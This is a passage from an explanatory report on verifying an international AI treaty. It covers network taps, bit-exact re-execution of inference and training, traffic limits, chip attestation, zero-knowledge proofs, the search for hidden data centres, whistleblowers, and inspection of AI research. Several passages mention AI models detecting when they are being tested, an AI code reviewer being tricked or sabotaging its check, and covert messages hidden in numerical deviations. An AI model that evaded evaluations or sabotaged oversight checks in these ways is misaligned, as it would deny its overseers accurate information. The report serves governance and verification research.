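Both sides must be able to trust every component, because a tap could skip some of the traffic the monitors need to check or send out more than hashes against the owner's wishes. A chip that both trusted would solve this, but Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up on making one. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya says specialists in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

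In his design, the only parts both sides must trust are ones that process no information. One is the fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. Inspectors can check it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's output gives the owner the same signal the monitors receive. The owner can then recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that nothing else went out.

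In the isolated facility, each side supplies its own computers, and a third party supplies another set. All the computers receive the same input, and no verdict leaves the facility until they agree. To re-run a large model at a practical speed, the computers need powerful AI chips, which may themselves be compromised. Cankaya withholds the owner's claimed answer from those chips, so that a sabotaged chip can't copy it and has to do the computation. A small, simple computer sends the chips only the question, then compares their result with the claimed answer.

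### Honest answers that do not match

Re-execution relies on a computation giving the same result each time, which often does not happen on AI chips because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each sum rounds down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together.

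*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in software that turns text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted the results by about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic, although repeating the same run gave identical results. In a chatbot, a shift of that size can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

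Researchers have developed statistical tests that would let monitors accept near matches, but any difference they tolerate gives a cheat room to hide messages in the deviations, or to alter the software and free up time for other work. Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that monitors need not tolerate any difference. A re-run reproduces every bit if the owner records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the chips shared the work, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it means storing one number. He has demonstrated the method on a small model, with four billion parameters, using software he has not yet tuned for speed.

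Exact repetition causes a bigger slowdown in training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put it at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. The penalty is much larger for one common way of splitting a larger model among chips, because the settings that make it repeatable today cut the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89 percent. They propose a replacement, but nobody has built it.

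Monitors do not have to repeat a whole training run to check it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE, in which the owner commits to hashes of the intermediate results between blocks of a model's layers. The client then chooses which layers and training steps to re-check. This is close to what Shavit proposed, with hashes taken inside the model as well as along the run.

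### Telling training from inference

Monitors can identify almost any piece of work by re-executing it, but this requires letting sensitive data into a shared facility. If a rule forbids only training, a less intrusive check may be enough, because training moves far more data between machines than other work does.

When many machines train one model together, each works on different text, and at every step they have to combine their corrections to the model. The corrections are about as large as the model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, they come to about 1.3 terabytes per step, and a step takes on the order of ten seconds, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). Machines that only answer questions have no corrections to combine. A rack of 72 chips doing this work needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for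 the questions and answers. If monitors capped the rack at that rate, sending the corrections for a single training step would take about eleven days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the difference on two machines with two A100 chips each.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB per second |
| Training that synchronises only every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
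| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB per second |
| Answering in text | About 0.01 MB per second on average |

A limit of 1 MB per second separated the two kinds of work, even when the "cheating" run synchronised rarely. But image generation came close to the limit, and loading a model onto the machines exceeded it. The meter was software on the owner's computers, and an average developer could have made it report false numbers. The biggest gap in the test is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Most of that work is inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether it would stay under the limit.

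Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes building the limit into hardware. The owner would divide the data centre into "pods" just large enough to run a model of a fixed size, with a limiter on each pod's outside connection. A router would send each request to a random pod, which would make it hard to link the parts of a secret training run. Developers would have to move web searches and other tools outside the pods. The company estimates that a cheat training a model ten times larger than today's largest would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. One of Anthropic's Claude models generated the analysis behind that estimate. Nobody has built the system or had experts try to break it.

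Lucid Computing concedes that its design offers weaker guarantees for models below the current frontier, which is a serious gap for the halt that Scher and colleagues want. Its example pod is a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. By the formula for training runs, one rack could complete 10^24 FLOP in about five months with hardly any outside traffic. Monitors of a halt would therefore also need re-execution. Traffic limits suit Plan A better, because it allows training below a ceiling and mainly has to stop much larger runs.

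Another test is how much data a computation takes in. A finished model needs about two megabytes of input to answer a question a million tokens (word fragments) long, whereas a training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much. An owner could split the run into small steps, but each step would need the weights produced by the previous one, which fill terabytes for a large model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference (running a finished model) naturally splits into small, separate pieces and that frontier training cannot. It proposes protocols that would let a data centre prove that all its work splits into such pieces without revealing what the work was.

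Regular memory wipes would make it harder to carry a half-trained model from one step to the next. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey for the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a method in which the monitors give the owner enough random numbers to fill a machine's entire memory and then ask for them back. The owner can return them all only if the machine has kept nothing else. The goal is to finish in minutes, but Cankaya expects a wipe to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in disks, during which the chips bring in no revenue.

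All these tests depend on training and inference staying different, and Ansari warns that the two may converge until regulators can no longer rely on the distinction. Plan A's monitors also have to look for forbidden research done purely by inference, which these tests cannot catch. A traffic meter would register nothing unusual, so the monitors would have to re-run samples of the work and judge its content.

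### Chips that report on themselves

An AI chip could produce much of the evidence itself. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing isolates a program so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate stating which model produced which output from which input. Baker and colleagues think this would eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing, because with every other method, monitors have to infer it from outside.

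They also think current chips are too easy to break. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a security module that Intel had put through a demanding certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so one bad design could mean replacing millions of chips.

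This may still be good enough for a company and its own country's regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates signed certificates for inference as "near-term", meaning that providers could meet a legal requirement for them within two or three years, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature in their services. The UK's AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

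*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, points out that confidential computing requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer. That trust is harder to establish between rival states. Chinese monitors, for example, would have to believe that Nvidia had not given the American government a way to forge certificates. Current versions also work poorly with the largest models. A more robust proposal, called FlexHEG, would attach a separate checking device to each AI chip inside a secure enclosure, but Ansari describes it as still at an early design stage.

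### Power meters

Sensors on the power supply reveal much less about the owner's business. Busy chips draw far more power than idle ones, so meter readings can show that an owner's report of switching off half the site is false. The readings also narrow down the utilisation figure that compute accounting depends on, but they can't identify the model. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine the sensors with re-execution of the logged work, to check whether the declared jobs account for the power used.

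To check declared jobs against power use, monitors need to predict how much power a given job should take on a given cluster, which is another open problem. An owner could run the declared jobs efficiently and blame the extra power used by undeclared jobs on bad code. Researchers at the May workshop presented initial work on recognising types of job from chips' power draw.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

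A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation is correct without learning anything else about it. Monitors who received such proofs would not need a shared facility, because the owner's data would never reach a machine the monitors controlled.

The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, which the same chip can run in under a second. But monitors need proofs only for a sample of requests. In Cankaya's example, the owner of 200,000 chips uses 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none fails in a day, monitors can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, he expects to need ten times as many chips, if the computation required keeps growing as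 slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests. On these numbers, spot checks of inference look practical sooner than the usual warnings about computation suggest.

Proving training is much further off. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models, and Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times. Existing systems also prove a simplified version of the arithmetic, without the rounding that real chips do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that both problems come from the current type of proof system and are not inherent to zero-knowledge proofs. To reduce the overhead, they propose that the developer commit to hashes throughout the run and then prove only randomly chosen steps. They would also build the proof software to check the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding.

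They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the developer's costs, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. The cost estimate leaves out generating the proofs, and nobody has checked it on a working system. The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues used to set their threshold, is a mixture-of-experts model.

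Since Shavit's paper, engineers have tried out several of the parts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two prototypes of physical network taps, from 2025 and 2026. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that re-runs model outputs despite the rounding problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A treaty would need all these parts to work together in a building with a hostile and very capable owner, and no published test has come close to those conditions.

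### The work left to people

Cankaya wants to remove manual inspection wherever possible, because the monitors in his design would screen millions of pieces of work a day and anyone who reads the data could leak it. People would mostly look after the equipment.

Someone has to choose the three sets of computers in the isolated facility, which need different makers and different software because machines from the same supplier may share the same hidden flaw. Engineers from both sides then have to make sure that every cable passes through a tap. They would pull out splitters at random and take them to a laboratory, cutting them open if necessary. Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps and supply them with power securely.

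He treats seals as only one layer of defence against a state, so the equipment also needs guarding. Guards, cameras and sensors would track who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. An inspector could carry secrets out, so the owner may insist on teams of people with different backgrounds who watch one another.

Mismatches will probably take up the most skilled staff time. If the owner cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, it has failed the check. But if a re-run gives a different answer, the owner may have lied, a setting in the records may be wrong, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. At a million checks a day, one false alarm in 100,000 would give investigators ten cases a day. Dismissing them all as glitches would let a cheat hide among them, but the agreement will not last long if investigators treat each one as a breach. Cankaya recalls the overconfident claims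 about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of deeper disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice, though he has not yet worked out the steps.

The owner also has reason to be suspicious of faults, because if the monitors' computer in the isolated facility is set up to disagree with the others, the missing verdict can leak one bit of secret information to the outside. The two sides would have to negotiate how many such faults to accept.

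In Plan A's world, an AI system could trace most mismatches to their cause faster than any engineer. But each government would still have to accept the diagnosis, and it would have the same reasons to distrust the other side's AI as it has to distrust the other side's chips.

Software can check whether a model is on the approved list, but people have to decide which models belong on it and whether a set of answers amounts to forbidden research. Negotiators also have to agree on what share of the computation can go unaccounted for. At the site with 10,000 H100s, even a 1% allowance would come to 10^23 FLOP a month, or 10^24 over ten months.

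## Who finds the data centres that nobody declared?

Network taps and re-run computations only help in data centres that monitors know about. How to find the others depends on who is hiding them. If a company is hiding one, its government can demand sales ledgers and electricity bills, or send the police. If the government itself is hiding one, its rival has to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

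### Following the sales records

The search begins with records, because chip makers know how many chips they shipped and to whom. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, have searched from the outside, using satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to show how much can be learned from public sources. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch's researchers traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They have located the buildings for only about three million chips, or 15 percent of the total, though they looked only for the largest sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, about 1.1 million are listed under China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and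 Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns the chips gives monitors a total to check, even though it doesn't tell them where the chips are. If the records show that a cloud company bought 50,000 chips and inspectors count 45,000 at its declared sites, the company has to explain the other 5,000.

Smuggling defeats this check because the records then show the wrong buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The low end is roughly what indictments and press investigations have already documented. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

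Plan A expects the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that governments could do much better than a small institute because they could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. But nobody has attempted such a search, and the smuggling estimate is a reason to doubt that it would find so many chips. Its median of 660,000 is about 3 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, twice the share that Plan A expects the governments to miss.

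That comparison is a little unfair to the plan, because its deal starts later. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, of which 660,000 would be only a third of one percent. The number of chips a state could divert just before the deal matters more. The project's analysis of covert programmes estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year ahead, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The missing 1.5 percent is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the project's own range.

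### Looking for the cooling

After the records have been searched, someone has to look for the buildings themselves. Ten thousand H100s fit into a hall of about 2,000 square metres, which looks like an ordinary warehouse from above. But the chips turn about ten megawatts of electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat has to stand outside.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
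|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers of this kind only pay for themselves above five to ten megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a hall a tenth of that size is suspicious, but a chiller on the roof of a small office block is not. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

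Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can still find most sites above ten megawatts, but that detection gets much harder below that. Their main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above ten megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and a classifier that normally caught half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere between that and ten. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

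Software can scan satellite images, but people have to check what it flags. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, analysts searching a million buildings would have a thousand to rule out. Satellite images are also unlikely to show whether a data centre is running AI or storing photographs, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Infrared images can at least show that a building is in use, because constantly running chips keep it at nearly the same temperature day and night.

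Electricity records show the same steadiness. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre doesn't use much less power at night. Smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified also draw steady power, so they can be mistaken for data centres. A utility can notice a ten-megawatt load, but inspectors need it to hand over its records, which it won't do in a country that is cheating.

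Satellites can observe a country without its permission. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and forbade interference. Aircraft can take pictures detailed to the centimetre, but a country can close its airspace to them. Eavesdropping on networks doesn't help much either, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the building from outside networks altogether.

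### When the owner is hiding it

All these estimates assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners do try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. An owner could generate its own electricity, so that no utility has a record of it, and put the chips underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers.

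Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the compressors and fans of an underground site, but only from nearby. Monitors can therefore use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country, and the owner can dampen the vibrations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding data centres on the seabed, where monitors would have to rely on heat, sound and underwater cameras. It is unclear whether anyone could build a cluster there large enough to train a frontier model.

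The smallest site that satellites can reliably find, even when nobody is hiding it, is more than 600 times larger than the sixteen-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's threshold for an absolute ban.

### Would a hidden project fall behind?

Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips were hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips. Counting each as one H100, they would draw 300 megawatts and, at 40 percent utilisation, would pass 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit in the draft bans, in just over three months. In the scenario's 2029, when there are 200 million chips, 1.5 percent would be three million.

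A hidden site of that size would be a disaster for a treaty meant to halt AI development, but Plan A only needs the hidden project to be slow. Plan A works through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station, and calculates how it would get the electricity and the smuggled chips. In that case, the hidden site has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The declared projects have about 100 million for AI research, 200 times as many, and computing power is one of the main drivers of progress. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also estimates that the world's total will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a hidden stock that stayed the same size would shrink about ten-thousandfold as a share of the total.

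Kokotajlo has a second argument for people who think that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could quickly do terrible things. If such a cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big AI companies, with far more chips, could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument for making a deal, but a weaker one for thinking the deal would be safe, because the declared projects would have to stop at the capability ceiling and the hidden one wouldn't. The number of years the hidden project needs would then matter more than how much slower it is than an unrestrained competitor, and Plan A depends on that number being more than ten.

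Better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute a hidden project needs. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI that runs on modest hardware. Plan A might help a hidden project, because the declared sites would publish their research. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability has been falling threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, 300,000 hidden chips could then do what would take about 18 billion today.

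The project answers that the deal would hold back algorithmic research and let progress come from additional chips, which a spy can't copy. A covert programme would then have to make most of its own discoveries. In a reply about a stricter deal that dismantles chip production, the project imagined such a programme making its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient in a decade. That would make 300,000 chips equivalent to between 3 million and 30 million today, possibly more than the whole world has now. So the plan's safety margin depends heavily on how well regulators can restrain research, which is harder to count than chips.

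A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that we would need some reason to expect much more effort to go into finding them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that several of the most important advances have different benefits at small and large scale, so a covert team would need a lot of chips to test such ideas properly. But Plan A's huge population of expert-level AI systems is an obvious reason to expect more effort, and some of them could be working at the hidden site.

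Another commenter expected a hidden project to run out of working chips, because most would break after about five years. That seems optimistic. At the American supercomputing centre where staff replaced 0.45 percent of Nvidia chips a year, about 96 percent would still be running after a decade at that rate, though the rate may well rise as chips age. The same commenter put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70 percent, in a world that had dismantled chip production. That figure is only a guess, but both a halt and Plan A would rely on spies to find what satellites miss.

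### The people who know

A secret data centre needs electricians, cooling technicians, hardware dealers and researchers, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues treat whistleblowers as a supplement to technical checks, but they do expect some to come forward. Governments would probably sign a treaty like theirs only if fear of AI were widespread, and some of the people working on a secret project would share that fear.

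Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover covert projects. Monitors would need to give people secure, anonymous ways to report and good reasons to use them. His model for rewards is the programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The programme gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, protects them from retaliation and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

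That formula is hard to apply to a treaty, because a government caught running a secret data centre may never pay a fine. The treaty body would need its own fund, perhaps with rewards tied to the value of the hardware. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a reward of 10 percent for exposing a site with 10,000 chips would be $31 million. Money alone may not be enough for someone if the government they are exposing could harm their relatives, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to the whole family.

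He would have leaders declare publicly that secret AI development is a serious offence, even when done under orders. The CIA's director, James Schlesinger, set a precedent in 1973 when he directed all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A cheating government could make the declaration insincerely, but it would still give its engineers an argument for disobeying.

Monitors can interview people with the right skills instead of waiting for volunteers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff at a site. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect researchers from being bullied or recruited by a foreign agency, but if the home government runs the secret project, it would be present when its own researchers are questioned. The draft treaty has a similar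 weakness, because domestic authorities would conduct most interviews and international monitors would mainly do spot checks.

Intelligence agencies can also trace payments for signs of chip rentals or unusual hiring. In a sting operation, officers could pose as recruiters for a covert project and see who accepts, or as customers looking for unregistered chips.

### Can a machine tell who is lying?

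Lie detection would make interviews far more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would use the results only to prompt further investigation, and would fund research into better methods. Plan A is more optimistic, and expects improved lie detectors to be one reason the parties can be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

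*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) mentions an AI model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy by analysing their faces, eyes and head movements. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to recruit spies for the CIA, adds that it would doubtless do worse outside the laboratory.

Even a lie-detection test that is 98 percent accurate would leave interviewers with a lot of work. Suppose monitors question 10,000 AI researchers, 50 of whom work on a secret project and lie about it. If the test is right 98 percent of the time for both liars and honest people, it would catch 49 of the 50 but also flag 199 innocent people, so only about one in five of those flagged would be lying. At 80 percent accuracy, it would catch 40 and wrongly flag 1,990.

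This may still be good enough for finding a data centre. The monitors need one person who leads them to the site, not proof that would convict anyone, and 248 people is a manageable number to investigate. The larger difficulty is that a government can keep its secret researchers off the interview list.

### Fewer witnesses

Automation may leave monitors with fewer people to ask. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If each of N people who know about a site has a probability p of revealing it in any year, and they decide independently, the chance that the secret survives for T years is:

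(1 − p)^(N × T)

If each of 200 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, the secret has about a 14 percent chance of lasting ten years. With 20 people, the chance rises to 82 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues under the same surveillance don't. But a site is clearly much easier to keep secret if AI systems can run it with a tenth of the staff.

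Monitors would first lose the ability to find covert projects by tracking their researchers. Scher points out that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware. A list of people capable of advancing frontier AI would be of little use once a covert project no longer needed any of them.

The people who build the site are harder to replace with machines in time to keep it secret. Plan A's hypothetical covert project diverts its chips in the year before the deal, when smuggling and excavation would still take many people. Those people would still know about the project throughout the decade in which it was supposed to catch up. A site built by robots in the mid-2030s would be much less exposed to informants, but by then monitors should control the supply of new chips. So the best time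 to recruit informants is before the treaty and in its first few years, while there are still plenty of them.

Mulligan argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI improves. When every country can afford good technical surveillance, an agent inside a ministry provides something that rivals don't have. AI will also make convincing forgeries common, and an intelligence officer can test a person's reliability over years, which nobody can do with an anonymous video. He thinks AI researchers may be unusually open to recruitment because many are uneasy about their own work. Appeals to beat China may not persuade them if they are worried about human extinction.

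Mulligan's argument is persuasive for data centres, up to a point. A government can trust pictures from its own satellites but may struggle to convince others that they are genuine. A witness who has worked at the site could help. But AI also makes false witnesses more convincing. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a career's worth of secrets, along with supporting photographs. He also expects cameras and small drones to make it far more dangerous for intelligence officers to meet real informants, whose reports they would need to expose the false ones.

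A report of a hidden data centre is easier to check than reports of most other secrets. If an informant names a valley, analysts can look there for unexplained heat and install seismic sensors, which are useless for searching a whole country. If they find nothing, they still have to decide whether the informant lied or the owner hid the site well.

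## Should a few inspectors or the whole public watch AI research?

Better algorithms can undo a cap on chips, so governments that want a cap to last have to limit research as well. Network taps and repeated computations can confirm that an experiment ran as declared, but not whether it was harmless safety work or a step towards a banned method. That depends on what the researchers were trying to learn, so somebody has to read the code, the results and the staff's discussion of them.

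Two proposals from the summer of 2026 differ on who should watch AI research. Whole-lab inspection would place government inspectors inside each leading AI company, while Plan A would publish the research for anyone to read.

### Inspectors inside the company

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Eight days later, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that governments need not wait for such tools. The United States and China could instead send inspectors into each other's companies, with physical access to offices and data centres and read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would see about as much as the company's own head of information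 security.

Much of what inspectors would read already exists. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors might only need permission to read these records. They could use AI agents to search them for possible violations, then question the people involved.

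The inspectors' most urgent task would be to stop AI systems from designing their own successors faster than people can follow. They would check a company's computing jobs, starting with the largest, to find out whether each was meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own, monitor how much compute the company uses to run models internally, and forbid AI systems from starting training runs.

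Sorting by size suits this rule because a company that automates its research must run many copies of a model. It works less well against a few people with a clever idea. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied took no more than eight H100s to develop. At a company with 100,000 H100s, an experiment of that size would use less than 0.01 percent of the chips and rank far down the inspectors' list.

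Inspectors could also limit post-training, the later stage that makes a model better at particular work such as coding. They would measure the model's abilities before and after, and block its release if they had improved too much. Because inspectors could see which skills the training data targets, they could allow training that makes a model harder to misuse, or better at medicine, and forbid the rest. But Scher warns that tests of a model's abilities can't give definitive evidence, partly because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Inspectors could treat an unexplained jump in scores as a reason to look further, but an unchanged score would be weak evidence that the model hadn't improved.

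AI Frontiers claims that all this requires no new invention. That seems right for a private company whose own government wants the rules kept. Staff who wanted to cheat would have to keep their messages, code and job records consistent with a false story, and any of them could report it. Cheating is harder to catch when the government orders it. The company owns the logs and could show inspectors a doctored copy, and a few researchers could plan the forbidden work in a room without computers. Network taps that produce tamper-evident records might expose the doctored copy, but engineers have built only prototypes. AI Frontiers expects the two countries to develop better checks during the extra years that inspection would provide. An agreement could therefore begin with existing technology, but that technology probably wouldn't be enough for long against a determined state.

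The commentary's main precedent is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But an inspector who reads a company's training code learns its method, whereas inspectors don't learn how to build a warhead by counting them.

### Resident inspectors and the bills in Congress

A closer precedent is domestic. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch daily operations and check compliance, so there are no long gaps between visits. Their job is easier than inspecting AI research, because a power plant is supposed to do much the same thing every day and inspectors can compare what the staff do with written procedures. AI research is harder to check this way because researchers are supposed to try things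 that nobody has tried before.

Some members of Congress want a similar arrangement for AI. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, announced the plan for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the discussion draft that followed the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Two competing bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

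The draft would also give new powers to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research, which whole-lab inspectors would look for first. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

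Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has moved towards the same idea. On 30 November he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In October his company had circulated a draft bill with a looser arrangement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which was based on reporting by Politico. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each company periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The company could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but a company that chose its own evaluator would still have a reason to prefer one that seldom found anything.

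### Checking research without reading all of it

Scher examines how governments could verify limits on AI research, but leaves open which research they should ban. He lists 28 verification methods, including full-time auditors in high-risk companies. He expects automated checks to be the best way to watch declared companies, with people called in only when a check raises a concern.

In AI-assisted code review, an AI system would screen all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without showing the file to anyone. The rival government would learn much less than from whole-lab inspection. But inspectors would have to be sure that the review covered every piece of code, that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI, and that the AI wasn't trying to sabotage the check.

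Signed staff attestations are much cheaper. Every so often, five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that the company was not doing or planning any banned research. Scher models this on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. He concedes that attestations would not work against a highly competent adversary. If five signatories knew of banned work and each had a one-in-ten chance of refusing to lie, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one refused (1 − 0.9^5), but a company that planned to cheat would pick five people who didn't know about the work.

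Companies could also register their research plans in advance, as drug companies do with clinical trials. An unregistered experiment would then be a violation whatever its content, and the researchers could hardly call it an accident. But research is hard to predict, so inspectors would have to approve plans without knowing where the work would lead.

Inspectors can also look for signs of secret projects in the large clusters that monitors already watch, by reviewing the code for every large training run and checking for undeclared methods. A team that discovers a better algorithm on a few hidden chips will want to use it in a large run. The team could still use its discovery on a smaller scale in its own hidden data centre.

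### Publishing the research

Plan A separates the data centres that serve customers from those that train models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that customers' use would stay private, while companies would publish logs of the work at the training sites in real time. Anyone could see how a company had trained each model, what architecture it had used and how it had tried to give the model good values.

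The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and certain training data would still stay in the building, and nobody inside or outside the company could look at them directly. The rest, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, would be kept in a database at the site. Members of the public could request items from the database or have an AI search it and write a report, and everything released would be copied to a free public archive. People could also buy computing time at the site to run their own experiments on the models.

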